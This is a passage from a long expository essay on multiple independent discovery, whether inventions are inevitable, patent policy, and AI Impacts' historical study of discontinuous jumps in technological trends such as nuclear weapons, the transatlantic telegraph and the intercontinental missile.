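The probability that a given man misses a given apple is 0.999, so the probability that all thousand miss it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.368. This is close to 1/e, where e is about 2.718. The probability that exactly one man reaches for it is also about 0.368, since any of the thousand could be that man and each has a one in a thousand chance of choosing it. There are about half a million possible pairs of men, and the probability that one particular pair chooses the apple is one in a million, so exactly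 two hands meet there with a probability of about ½ × 0.368, or 0.184. More generally, if each idea has an average of *μ* discoverers, the probability that it has exactly *k* is

P(*k*) = e^(−*μ*) *μ*^*k* / *k*!

where *k*! means 1 × 2 × … × *k*. Statisticians call this a Poisson distribution. The table compares its predictions for 1,000 ideas and a *μ* of 1 with Merton's list.

| Independent discoverers | Predicted number of ideas | Merton's list |
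|---|---:|---:|
| None | 368 | not known |
| One | 368 | not counted |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five | 3 | 6 |
| Six or more | 0.6 | 11 |

In the model, people find 63 per cent of the ideas and miss the other 37 per cent. They find 26 per cent of all the ideas more than once, so about 42 per cent of the ideas they find are multiples. Multiples can therefore be very common even when it is far from certain that a given idea will be found.

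The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested the model on the lists by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. His *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of summaries of his papers, reports that the model predicted almost all the variation in how many discoverers each multiple had. In 1978 he concluded that scientific progress is largely indeterminate, and that luck matters too much for either the "great genius" theory or the theory of social inevitability to be tenable. The next year he analysed 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. He found that chance explained the results best, followed by the spirit of the times.

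If discoveries were nearly inevitable, multiples would be much more common than in any of the estimates. For an idea to have a 99 per cent chance of discovery, *μ* must be about 4.6, and then about 95 per cent of discoveries would be multiples. Potter's figure of 38 per cent corresponds to a *μ* of about 0.9. A criticism in *Multiple Discovery* (2026) is that an account of science based on multiples doesn't explain discoveries made only once. The model accounts for these singletons as ideas that happened to have one discoverer.

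But the 37 per cent is a prediction about undiscovered ideas, which no list can include. If we apply the model to Hill and Stein's proteins, a multiple rate of 2.9 per cent gives a *μ* of about 0.06, which would mean that scientists had missed 94 per cent of the structures within their reach. This estimate is not believable. Scientists can see what others have solved and move on to something else, while Price's blindfolded men all reach at once. An idea that everyone misses in one decade may also be found in the next.

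Merton wrote that historians usually know who made a discovery but not how many others worked on the same problem and failed, so nobody knows how many people it takes to make a solution likely. He therefore warned funding agencies against treating all duplicated research as waste. In the Poisson model, for example, extra effort that doubles *μ* from 1 to 2 raises the share of discoveries that are multiples from 42 to 69 per cent, but it also reduces the share of ideas that everyone misses from 37 to 14 per cent.

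The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner objected in 1983 that discoveries are not independent events, because scientists are less likely to repeat a result once someone has published it. They proposed a model that accounted for communication. Simonton replied with a series of computer simulations. Some let scientists learn of one another's successes and failures, and some let the chance of success vary. All of them produced the same pattern of doubles, triples and larger multiples, but they differed in how many ideas went undiscovered. These results support the Poisson distribution as a description of the lists, but they also undermine using the lists to estimate how many ideas nobody found.

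The model also fits the last row of the table poorly. It predicts fewer than one discovery with six or more discoverers, but Merton had 11. The most likely explanation is that some ideas are much easier or more attractive than others. Suppose that half of all ideas have a *μ* of 0.2 and half have a *μ* of 1.8, so the average is still 1. People then miss 82 per cent of the first group but only 17 per cent of the second. Overall, they miss 49 per cent of ideas, and 55 per cent of discoveries are multiples. Both figures are higher than when all ideas are equally easy, so a high rate of multiples may be weak evidence about the ideas that few people pursue.

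### When are two discoveries the same?

Critics attacked Ogburn and Thomas's list for being imprecise about what made two discoveries the same, as INSEAD Knowledge notes. The economist Jacob Schmookler argued in 1966 that such lists often confuse a general class of inventions with a particular member of it. Five men may each have built a steamboat, but not all the same one. The historian Edward Constant made a similar point in 1978, using steam turbines and water wheels as examples. Gustaf de Laval's best-known turbine drives one very fast wheel with jets of steam, while Charles Parsons's passes the steam through many rows of blades, with the pressure dropping a little at each row. Potter lists the steam turbine as a multiple, although he notes that the two designs differed.

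In science, two people can also write down the same result without seeing the same significance in it. The economist Don Patinkin proposed in 1983 crediting an author with a discovery only if it was part of the work's "central message" rather than a passing remark. He had used this test to reject claims that other economists had anticipated John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory*.

Gregor Mendel's work on peas is harder to classify. He published it in 1866, and three botanists reported similar results in 1900, which became a standard example of rediscovery. Brannigan's *The Reification of Mendel* argues that Mendel mainly wanted to know whether crossing plants could produce new species, and that later scientists reinterpreted his experiments to fit their own debate about variation and natural selection. If so, Mendel and his rediscoverers found similar ratios among their plants but were answering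 different questions.

Patinkin's test is useful for deciding who deserves credit for a theory, but less useful for deciding whether an invention depended on one person. A power company that could not buy Parsons's turbine might have managed with de Laval's different design, and the question would then be how much performance it lost. Similarly, Potter would not credit Lilienfeld as a co-inventor of the transistor, but he counts Lilienfeld's 1926 patent as evidence that the idea did not depend on Bell Labs.

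A stricter definition of multiple discovery would not strengthen the case for inevitability. Suppose *μ* is 1 and a strict judge rejects half of all claims to a discovery at random. The remaining claims still follow a Poisson distribution, but *μ* falls to 0.5 and the share of discoveries that are multiples falls from 42 to 23 per cent. A real judge would not reject claims at random, but removing doubtful claimants cannot increase the number of multiples.

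*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) applies a broad definition of multiple discovery to more than 40 million journal articles. A paper displaces an earlier work it cites when later authors cite the new paper without also citing the earlier one. Two or more papers that independently displace the same work count as a multiple. Li and colleagues found many more large multiples than a Poisson distribution would predict. They regard this as evidence against the Poisson model and for Merton's view that discoveries come from their historical context rather than from individual genius.

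The excess of large multiples agrees with the last row of Merton's list. But two papers can displace the same reference for different reasons, for instance if one corrects the reference's method and the other applies its result to a new field. More authors also have the opportunity to displace a well-known reference, which would produce some large groups even if their papers had little else in common.

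## Why do several people reach the same invention, and would it have come without them?

Counts of multiple discoveries show how often people duplicate one another's work, but not why. Historians and economists have offered four main explanations. The necessary knowledge and parts may have become available to many people at once, many people may have felt the same need, rivals may have raced for the same reward, or several people may have been lucky. These explanations are compatible, but they predict different patterns.

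If a missing prerequisite held an invention back, several people should reach it soon after the prerequisite appears. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce worked for rival American firms and built the integrated circuit, a complete electrical circuit in one piece of semiconductor, within months of each other. Lemley quotes Noyce as saying that somebody else would soon have done it, because the knowledge already existed and the materials had just become available. Physics also limits which designs work, so independent inventors tend to arrive at similar ones.

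If need causes invention, inventions should follow changes in prices or habits, even when the technique has been available for years. The economist Jacob Schmookler attributed the timing of the automobile more to economic and social change than to new technology. But need alone can't explain the timing of the aeroplane, since people had wanted to fly for centuries.

A race requires rivals who know about each other and a prize that they can't all win. Races should produce near ties, because each rival hurries when another gets close. In 2001 a public project and a private company, each aware of the other's work, published the human genome within two months of each other. Near ties wouldn't be expected from chance alone. If people search separately and succeed at irregular times, some inventions will have two discoverers and others one, as in Price's model of men reaching for apples. Lemley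 adds that the rare inventions with a single discoverer often began with an accident or a mistake in an experiment.

### Twelve routes to the conservation of energy

The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn examined an unusually large multiple in his 1959 paper "Energy Conservation as an Example of Simultaneous Discovery". The conservation of energy is the principle that heat, motion, electricity and other forms of energy can change into one another while the total stays the same. Kipnis (2014), in *Thermodynamics and Mechanical Equivalent of Heat*, quotes Kuhn's list of twelve men who found all or part of it, mostly between 1830 and 1850. Kuhn put them in three groups:

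- Robert Mayer, James Joule, Ludwig Colding and Hermann von Helmholtz stated a general principle and applied it with numbers between 1842 and 1847.
- Sadi Carnot, Marc Séguin, Karl Holtzmann and Gustave Hirn each concluded that heat and work are interchangeable at a fixed rate, and calculated the rate.
- Carl Mohr, William Grove, Michael Faraday and Justus von Liebig described a single "force" that could appear as heat, electricity or motion, but that nothing could create or destroy.

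They came to the problem from different occupations. According to *Scientific and Technical Understanding of Energy*, Mayer was a physician on a Dutch ship off Java, Joule a brewer in Manchester, Colding an engineer in Copenhagen and Helmholtz a surgeon in the Prussian army.

Joule began by building electric motors. Bowler and Morus (2020) explain in *The Conservation of Energy* that he wanted to know how much work the motors did for the zinc their batteries consumed, just as steam engineers measured an engine's "duty" by the coal it burned. This led him to ask how much heat a given amount of work produces. In 1845 he reported an experiment in which falling weights turned a paddle wheel in water, warming it. He calculated that warming a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit takes 890 foot-pounds of work. The modern figure is about 778.

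Carnot began with the steam engine. In his 1824 book, he treated heat as a fluid that does work by passing from a hot body to a cold one, as water does by falling through a mill, and he assumed that none of the heat disappears. He later changed his mind and calculated a rate for converting heat into work, equivalent to about 674 foot-pounds in Joule's units, but this calculation became public only in 1878.

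Kuhn thought three conditions made the discovery possible at that time. First, experimenters had learned many ways to turn one natural power into another. Volta's battery of 1800 produced electricity from chemicals, and Hans Christian Ørsted found in 1820 that an electric current could move a magnetised needle. Thomas Seebeck then produced electricity from heat, and Faraday produced it by moving a magnet. Second, engineers and scientists were interested in engines. Third, German *Naturphilosophie* taught that all natural powers were aspects of one underlying cause. Bowler and Morus see the interest in engines and the search for conversions as parts of one effort to get work out of nature efficiently.

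Kuhn's account helps explain why nobody discovered the principle in 1780, before most of these conversions were known. But he chose his three conditions after he knew the outcome, and a list of twelve successes cannot show how many people worked under the same conditions and missed the principle.

The twelve were also less isolated than Kuhn believed. He wrote that Mayer, Joule and Colding worked in complete ignorance of one another. *Kuhn Revisited*, a conference paper from July 2026, expands his list to 20 people and argues that nearly all of them were in contact with some of the others or knew of their relevant work. Mayer's publications of 1842 and 1845 were much more widely known than historians had thought. The paper also puts more weight on the growing acceptance that heat is a motion of molecules, which let scientists extend an existing conservation law from mechanics to heat.

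Kipnis questions why Kuhn included Carnot and Hirn for work that was unknown before 1850. Kuhn had already said that influence did not matter for his purpose, and he was right. An unpublished calculation is strong evidence of independent discovery because nobody else could have copied it.

It is less clear that all twelve discovered the same thing. Kipnis counted the names cited in 124 articles published between 1845 and 1872. Joule appears in 74 of them, while Grove, Liebig and Faraday together have only seven mentions. The articles also discuss the rate of exchange between heat and work far more often than the conservation of energy. The case for multiple discovery is therefore strong for that rate but weaker for the general principle.

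### Should patents reward inventions that others would have made?

Lemley believes that almost all significant inventions have two or more independent inventors. He argues that if patents should go only to inventions that others could not have made, the United States should issue very few patents and refuse them for most of the important inventions. It issued 219,614 patents in 2010.

Lemley also rejects three other justifications for patents. One is that a patent lets a single company coordinate research on a new idea, but this makes little sense if many people are about to have the same idea. Another is that patents encourage companies to develop inventions into products. He replies that most first inventors are bad at this and use their patents to delay others. Finally, he doubts that patents are useful mainly for the information they disclose, because engineers seldom learn from patents.

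His examples include the electric telegraph. Ruling on Samuel Morse's patent, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that Morse, Carl von Steinheil, Charles Wheatstone and Edward Davy had invented the telegraph so nearly at the same time that none could have relied on the others. Similarly, William Sawyer and Albon Man patented an incandescent lamp with a carbonised paper filament before Edison found that bamboo worked better. Joseph Swan sued Edison in England and won, which forced the two to merge their businesses there.

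Lemley also cites evidence that 90 to 98 per cent of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors rather than copiers. But a broad patent can cover devices that differ greatly from the original, so an independent inventor who is sued for infringement hasn't necessarily made the same invention.

His general conclusion is also so broad that nearly every invention fits it. He writes that even the most radical inventions generally come from independent inventors, from gradual development by several people, or from both, and nearly every invention has precursors and later improvements. He includes the laser, for example, though he acknowledges that its rival claimants had worked together at Columbia University. His cases refute the idea of a sole inventor more convincingly than they show that most inventions are multiples.

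Even well-documented multiples would not show that patents are unnecessary. If two companies hurry to finish an invention because each hopes for a patent, both may succeed, but perhaps neither would have tried without the reward. Lemley suggests that patents may be useful because the fear of losing a race speeds up invention, although he finds the historical support for this uneven. Patent races clearly don't explain every multiple, since Newton and Leibniz could not patent the calculus, and Newton did not hurry to publish it.

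### Do new machines descend from old ones?

Historians of technology have disagreed about whether important inventions break with the past or continue a gradual development. In the 1930s the American sociologist S. C. Gilfillan used the history of the ship to argue that inventions accumulate through countless small changes. The economic historian Abbott Payson Usher allowed for acts of insight, but thought each depended on earlier work and needed later revision. He therefore saw a major invention as a combination of many such acts by different people.

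In *The Evolution of Technology* (1988), the historian George Basalla argued that every new artefact descends from an earlier one. One of his examples is the cotton gin, the machine that separates cotton fibre from its seeds. Eli Whitney's gin of 1793 had ancestors in Indian gins that squeezed the seeds out between rollers, and Lemley notes that Joseph Eve had developed a powered, self-feeding roller gin by 1788. But a machine with a clear ancestor can still work on a new principle. Whitney replaced the rollers with wire teeth that pulled the fibre through slits. The historian Angela Lakwete, whom Lemley cites, considers this a real departure from a design that had lasted thousands of years.

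The economist Joseph Schumpeter emphasised such departures, remarking that however many mail coaches one adds together, one never gets a railway. Basalla could reply that railways had predecessors too, since horses had long pulled wagons along rails at mines and steam engines had long pumped water. Both would be right, because Basalla's claim is about where the parts came from, while Schumpeter's is about whether more of the old product could have done the same job.

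In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), Joel Mokyr distinguished macroinventions, which are radical new ideas without clear precedent, from microinventions, which improve and adapt existing techniques. He thought both mattered, because a macroinvention may be nearly useless until many microinventions have improved it.

### The turbojet and the limits of the propeller

The historian Edward Constant studied the turbojet as an example of a real break with earlier technology. A turbojet compresses air, burns fuel in it and uses the hot gas to turn a turbine that drives the compressor. The gas then leaves at high speed and pushes the aircraft forward. The turbojet's pioneers began work while propeller aircraft were still improving quickly. They had concluded from aerodynamic theory that propellers would eventually fail at high speed, and that compressors and turbines could become efficient enough to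 replace them. Constant called this kind of expected failure a "presumptive anomaly".

The problem is that the tip of a propeller blade moves forward with the aircraft while it turns. If the aircraft flies at speed *v*, and a propeller of diameter *D* makes *n* turns a second, the speed of the tip through the air is

√(*v*² + (π*Dn*)²).

Suppose a three-metre propeller turns 25 times a second. Its tips move through the air at about 256 metres per second when the plane flies at 100 metres per second, and at about 309 when it flies at 200, or about 450 miles per hour. Sound travels at only about 295 metres per second in the cold air at high altitude, so at the higher speed shock waves form on the blades and waste much of the engine's power. A more powerful piston engine would not solve this problem.

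Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, applied for a patent on a turbojet in 1930. Hans von Ohain, a German physicist, began work on his in 1933, and an aircraft with one of his engines flew in August 1939. One with Whittle's engine flew in May 1941. Whittle's patent had been published long before then, but historians generally accept that the two men worked independently.

Constant thought that economic conditions could not explain such breaks, and that personality might explain why one inventor makes one while a similarly trained colleague does not. But Whittle and von Ohain invented the turbojet independently, which suggests that a rare personality was not the only cause. Both could draw on the same aerodynamic theory and foresee the same limit. Knowing the theory was not sufficient either, because most aircraft engineers also knew it and kept improving piston engines.

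### A test on English patents

*Patterns of Innovation during the Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, Tartari and Tranchero, 2020) tested the distinction between macroinventions and microinventions on all 13,070 patents granted in England from 1700 to 1850. It scored each patent by how often the engineering and legal literature of the time mentioned it, how many of ten modern reference works on the history of technology mentioned it, and how many of nine biographical sources mentioned its inventor. It adjusted these scores for decade and industry and combined them into one index. The top 0.5 per cent, about 65 patents, counted as macroinventions, and Watt's separate condenser ranked first among them.

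If macroinventions depend heavily on luck, as Mokyr argued, they should arrive at irregular intervals rather than in waves. Nuvolari and colleagues found that a Poisson process, in which each event is independent of the others, described them well. Microinventions should cluster, with busy years tending to follow busy years, if they build on each other and respond to business conditions. The study found that they did cluster, and that their growth rose and fell with the economy. This correlation was weak over the whole period (0.17) but stronger after 1800 (0.43).

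The macroinventions also came earlier, with more than half arriving by 1800, compared with only 16 per cent of the microinventions. This fits Mokyr's view that radical ideas open the way for small improvements, but the gap arises mainly because ordinary patents became much more common in the nineteenth century. The macroinventions were not unusually early, since a constant rate over the 150 years would have put two-thirds of them before 1800.

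The economic historian Robert Allen has argued that high wages, rather than luck, explain the British macroinventions. Turning a radical idea into a working machine was expensive, so investors needed the prospect of large savings on labour. Nuvolari and colleagues found that 38 per cent of macroinventions saved labour, compared with 15 per cent of all patents in the eighteenth century. This is consistent with Allen's theory but does not show that high wages were the cause. Their results did not support his suggestion that outsiders to a trade made most of its macroinventions, and they found that engineers were more likely than others to produce them.

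Nuvolari and colleagues conclude that Mokyr and Allen describe different conditions for the same success. Economic incentives influence where inventors search, but whether they find anything depends partly on luck. Watt's condenser needed both a sudden idea on a Sunday walk and more than ten years of expensive development.

The study is better evidence about importance than about novelty. Mokyr defined macroinventions by their lack of a clear precedent, while the index measures how much attention a patent and its inventor received. Watt's condenser ranks first in the index, although it improved an engine that had been in use for half a century. About 65 events in 150 years are too few to rule out moderate clustering. The study also leaves out unpatented inventions, including Samuel Crompton's spinning mule, one of the most important textile machines of the period.

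### How long did inventions wait?

If prerequisites are the main constraint, inventions should appear soon after they become possible. Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* (Crawford, 2022) proposes a simple model of the delay. An invention does not appear until it is technically possible and somebody would pay for it. After that, people search by trial and error, so the exact date is partly random. The average wait is shorter when more people do research, when they communicate faster, or when the potential market is larger. Crawford would therefore not be surprised by a wait of many years for a recent invention, several decades for one from the eighteenth or nineteenth century, or centuries for an earlier one.

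Potter tried to measure such delays in a 2026 study of 166 inventions by comparing the date of each invention with the date when people could straightforwardly have made it. Ninety per cent came within 50 years of that date, and the gaps shrank over time. However, the dates were estimated by a language model rather than by historians who had examined each case.

These estimates depend heavily on what counts as a prerequisite. Crawford was surprised that navies did not adopt flag signalling until the late 1700s, since flags are simple, until he read that sailors needed telescopes to make out flags at a distance. That prerequisite moved the starting date much later. A language model learns from histories written with hindsight, which often present the last part to arrive as the missing one, so it may place the starting date too close to the invention. Crawford cannot think of a delay that his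 own model fails to explain, but this may be because one can usually find another prerequisite.

The sample also leaves out things that have long been possible but that nobody has invented yet. This can make recent gaps look shorter than they are, because an invention that became possible in 1990 cannot yet have a gap of 50 years.

Taken at face value, the result gives a rough idea of how much one inventor matters. Suppose that once an invention is possible, somebody makes it with the same probability each year. If 90 per cent of inventions appear within 50 years, that probability is about 4.5 per cent, the average wait is about 22 years, and half of the inventions appear within 15. If one inventor among many had died young, the invention would typically have come about 15 years later, because in this model the yearly chance of success does not depend on how long people have already waited.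 The true delay would be shorter for recent inventions and for those that a rival was close to making.

### Replaceable inventors can take large steps

When two people invent something independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus, the evidence supports the conclusion that either could have been replaced at about that time, given the knowledge, tools and rewards they shared. This is narrower than the conclusion Ogburn, Thomas and Merton drew from multiple discoveries, that discoveries become inevitable once conditions are right. Even an invention bound to come eventually might have come much later. A 15-year delay would have moved penicillin's first wide use from the Second World War to the late 1950s.

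Whether several people reached an invention independently doesn't show how large a step it was. Whittle and von Ohain both replaced the piston engine and propeller with the jet engine, which worked on a different principle. Teams in Paris and New York both found the neutrons that make a nuclear chain reaction possible, which led to a far denser source of energy than coal. The available estimates, though uncertain, suggest that independent discovery is more common among major inventions than minor ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it were a sign of small steps.

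The presence of rivals may still be some evidence, though weak, that progress will be smooth. When many people work on the same problem, they tend to take each small improvement as soon as it becomes possible, so there is less chance for a large gap to build up between what exists and what could exist. But this applies only where intermediate steps are available, and there was no fuel halfway between coal and uranium for rival teams to find.

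## How often does measured technological progress jump?

The gap between coal and uranium is an extreme case. To estimate how common such gaps are, AI Impacts collected historical measurements for 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages. It found ten events that each put some metric more than a century ahead of a clear earlier trend. Such jumps were rare in any one year, but they made up about a seventh of the progress in the average trend. The project deliberately looked for trends with jumps, so its figures probably overstate how common jumps are.

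### How the project measured a jump

AI Impacts researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might have jumped. They asked acquaintances and online forums, offered a public bounty and searched the web for graphs with abrupt changes. Their *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that they then chose metrics largely according to what data they could find. They left out metrics that were almost bound to jump for dull reasons, such as the amount of seltzer a shop delivers to one street, which could jump when a single household starts ordering from it.

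The researchers then calculated how many years early each new record came. They judged for themselves when the earlier trend began and whether it was linear or exponential. Because they subtracted the years since the last record, a long pause followed by a return to the old trend did not count as a jump. They called a jump robust only if the earlier trend was clear.

Nuclear weapons illustrate how much the assumed shape of a trend can matter. The relative effectiveness of an explosive is the weight of TNT that would do the same job as one unit of its own weight. In round numbers, the best explosives went from 0.5 to 2 on this scale in a thousand years, and the first nuclear bombs then reached about 4,500. If the old trend was a straight line, it rose by 0.0015 a year, and the jump was worth

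(4,500 − 2) / 0.0015 ≈ 3 million years.

If it was a constant percentage growth rate, the jump was worth

1,000 × ln(4,500/2) / ln(2/0.5) ≈ 5,600 years.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* assumes percentage growth and puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress. Its data start with gunpowder at 0.5 in the year 800 and reach only 1.85 in 1942, so the old growth rate is slightly lower than in the round numbers and the jump is slightly longer. Assuming linear growth instead would make the jump about 500 times as long, but both results are far above the project's threshold of a century. The 4,500 figure for nuclear weapons is an underestimate, because it counts the weight of the whole bomb, while the older figures count only the explosive.

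### Were nuclear weapons a jump in cost?

The same case study also compares what different explosives cost for the same energy. The figures are in 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---:|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,400 |
| One more plutonium bomb, 1946 | $16,800 |
| Average bomb by 1946, including development | $111,000 |
| American plan of 2013 for 3,000 weapons | $400 |

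By this measure the first nuclear bombs were no cheaper than TNT and may have been more expensive, but the evidence is weak. The figure of about $25 million for one more bomb comes from an anecdote in which the pilot gave it to an admiral who asked, just before take-off, what his bomb had cost. The prices for TNT and ammonium nitrate leave out the rest of the bomb, so they understate the cost of conventional weapons. Both prices are also from 1920, so they don't establish a trend from which to calculate a discontinuity.

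AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the metrics people care about most, because people search hard for improvements and usually find many small ones. The cost figures partly support this idea. But a general who tracked only the cost of explosive energy would have had no warning that one aircraft could soon destroy a city, because that depended more on energy per unit of weight.

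AI Impacts doubts that the threshold in the chain reaction caused the jump, and attributes it mainly to the difference between nuclear and chemical energy. Its *What's up with nuclear weapons?* adds that the United States tried to build the bomb almost as soon as it realised it was feasible. So by the time physicists discovered that a bomb was possible, it seems to have already been worth its cost. If they had known about fission decades earlier, the decision to build one might have waited until the economy had grown enough to afford it.

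### Ten large jumps

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events that produced large, robust discontinuities. Katja Grace was one of the main researchers on the project, which estimated the sizes given below.

| Date | Event | Metric | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---:|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | 8,500 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern* steamship | Size of the largest ship | 400 |
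| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | 132 |
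| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per unit of weight | 6,800 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental missile | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 500 |
| 1987 | YBCO, a ceramic superconductor | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Only some of these events resemble the discovery of fission. The closest is the discovery of the superconductor YBCO. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature, and physicists took the accepted theory to rule out any that worked at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 researchers found a superconductor that worked at roughly that limit, and it was a ceramic, an unexpected kind of material. The next year YBCO, a related ceramic, worked at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero.

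Other jumps had more to do with what someone was willing to pay for. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel's *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The German army used the Paris Gun to shell Paris from 75 miles away. It had a small payload and a barrel that wore out quickly, and it was only accurate enough to hit a city. Grace suggests that people could have built such a gun some time earlier but had no good reason to.

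The size of the *Great Eastern*'s jump also depends heavily on the assumed trend. The project lacked a full record of the largest ships, so it used British warships, whose size had been growing faster than a constant percentage rate. On a steeper curve that fits the warships, the *Great Eastern* came 11 to 13 years early instead of about 400.

### How common were they?

Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one large, robust jump, and 20 had at least one jump if smaller and doubtful ones are included. On average, large, robust jumps accounted for 14 per cent of a trend's total progress.

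AI Impacts gives two rates for large robust jumps. The average trend had 0.001 a year, or 0.1 per cent, but the rate across all the years of all the trends together was only about 0.02 per cent. The two rates can differ because a few trends cover thousands of years. For example, if one trend has a single jump in 100 years and another has one in 10,000, their rates are 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent a year, which average about 0.5 per cent. But together they have two jumps in 10,100 years, which is only about 0.02 per cent a year.

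If a trend has a 0.1 per cent chance of a large robust jump each year, it has about a 5 per cent chance of one in half a century, compared with about 1 per cent at a yearly rate of 0.02 per cent. Neither rate is a good guide to modern technology, because both include long stretches of ancient history with little data, while nine of the ten events happened between 1858 and 1987. The modern rate was probably higher, although better records also make recent jumps easier to find.

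Jumps were most common in what the project calls product features, such as the size of a ship, which are desirable but not the main purpose of the product. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, including doubtful ones, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. Six trends measured something close to a product's main purpose, such as the amount of cotton one worker could clean in a day, and none of them had a large jump. This fits the idea that people leave few easy gains in a metric they care about, though six trends is a small sample.

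### Jumps from crossing a threshold

The Atlantic flight of 1919 was a jump in the speed of crossing the ocean, even though aircraft had been getting faster for years. Passenger liners had raised the record for the crossing from about 11 knots in 1841 to about 26 in 1909, or by 0.22 knots a year. John Alcock and Arthur Brown then flew across at about 106 knots. At the old rate, that gain of 80 knots would have taken about 361 years. Since ten years had passed since the last record, the flight was about 351 years ahead of the trend.

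Aircraft could not compete for this record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing, so their earlier gains in speed had no effect on it. Grace calculates that if the Wright Flyer had had the range to cross in 1903 at its top speed of 30 miles per hour, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. By 1919 aircraft were about four times as fast as the fastest liner, and the whole difference appeared in the record at once.

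With the intercontinental missile, the threshold itself required a high speed. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so it can go far only if it starts fast. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile launched at speed *v* and an angle of 45 degrees travels a distance *R* = *v*²/*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Its speed over the ground is *v*/√2, so

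ground speed = √(*gR*/2).

Any ballistic missile able to make a 2,600-kilometre ocean crossing would have travelled at about 3,600 metres per second, or 6,900 knots. That is about 24 times the previous record in the project's data, 288 knots, set by an airliner in 1945. The Soviet R-7, first tested successfully in August 1957, reached about 10,000 knots and could have gone from Moscow to New York in about 24 minutes.

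Forecasters could have predicted both jumps if they had tracked the range of aircraft and the speed of missiles, which determined their range. Grace points out that somebody who saw rockets improving faster than aeroplanes could have predicted a leap in the speed of long-range weapons. Past Atlantic crossings alone would have given no sign of it.

### Famous inventions that did not jump

Penicillin cured syphilis, so the researchers expected a jump in records of the disease. Deaths from syphilis in the United States did fall steeply, but the fastest drop came slightly before doctors could have used penicillin widely. The previous drug was already fairly effective, though very unpleasant to take. Shortly before that drug, doctors had used mercury, and some had deliberately infected patients with malaria. Penicillin was much easier on patients, which probably led more of them to accept treatment.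 The project found no good measurements of this benefit, so its failure to find a jump is weaker evidence that none occurred than it would be for a technology with a complete record.

Eli Whitney's cotton gin is similar. An improved version from 1795 cleaned about 333 pounds of cotton per worker per day, against about 125 for a 1788 gin. AI Impacts estimates that Whitney's design was 10 to 25 years early, but does not call the jump robust because the data are sparse and unreliable. Two less famous gins, from 1747 and 1788, appear to be more than a thousand years early, probably because records of earlier machines are missing. American cotton production was already growing very fast before Whitney's gin, and people kept using other kinds of gin for at least sixty years.

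### Poor first versions and fast progress around them

Rick Korzekwa, another of the project's researchers, concludes in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022) that the first version of a major technology almost always has very little practical value. He thinks this is because inventors concentrate on the one quality they need to make it work and sacrifice others. Alcock and Brown's aeroplane was a modified bomber that only just got across the Atlantic, and nobody could have run a passenger service with it. Theodore Maiman was the first to build a laser partly because his competitors were attempting more useful designs, which were harder to get right.

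The same compromise helps explain why product features jump more often than overall performance. An engineer who gives up accuracy, payload and durability can increase a gun's range enormously. The first transatlantic telegraph was a great advance for short messages, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words. At that rate, a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The telegraph also failed after about a month.

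Korzekwa also finds that progress is often fast after a major advance. Within ten years of the first nuclear bombs, for instance, the United States had artillery shells nearly as powerful and other bombs about a thousand times more powerful. The first version of a technology can be improved in many easy ways, and engineers can learn from using it. He notes exceptions, such as computer hardware, which improved steadily through several changes in the underlying technology.

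His third pattern is that lesser-known but substantial advances often come shortly before the famous one. During the Second World War, the American bomb project developed explosive-driven flashes far brighter than any searchlight, 15 to 20 years before lasers became the brightest light sources. Advances like this often reduced or removed the jumps the researchers had expected. Korzekwa is less sure of this pattern, because technology was accelerating for most of the period from 1700 to 1950. When progress is accelerating, the years before almost any invention will look fast compared with earlier ones.

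Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. For instance, the record temperature for superconductors rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before YBCO was discovered and by nearly 6 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump suggests that more fast progress will follow.

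But the method itself produces some of this overlap. Suppose a metric has risen by 1 unit a year and then begins to rise smoothly by 20 units a year. With yearly data, the first new point is 20 units higher, which is 20 years' progress in one year and therefore a 19-year discontinuity. With monthly data for the same metric, each new point shows 20 months' progress in one month and is only 19 months early, far short of the project's ten-year minimum.

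### Can a choice of metric remove any jump?

Some critics of the project conclude from such examples that the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress is nearly useless. They argue that with enough archival work, a historian can always find some quantity that rose smoothly, even if only a few specialists were watching it. One critic suggested asking instead whether an advance was sudden for the people it affected. For example, the growth of European ships may have seemed gradual to shipbuilders but sudden to the Aztecs.

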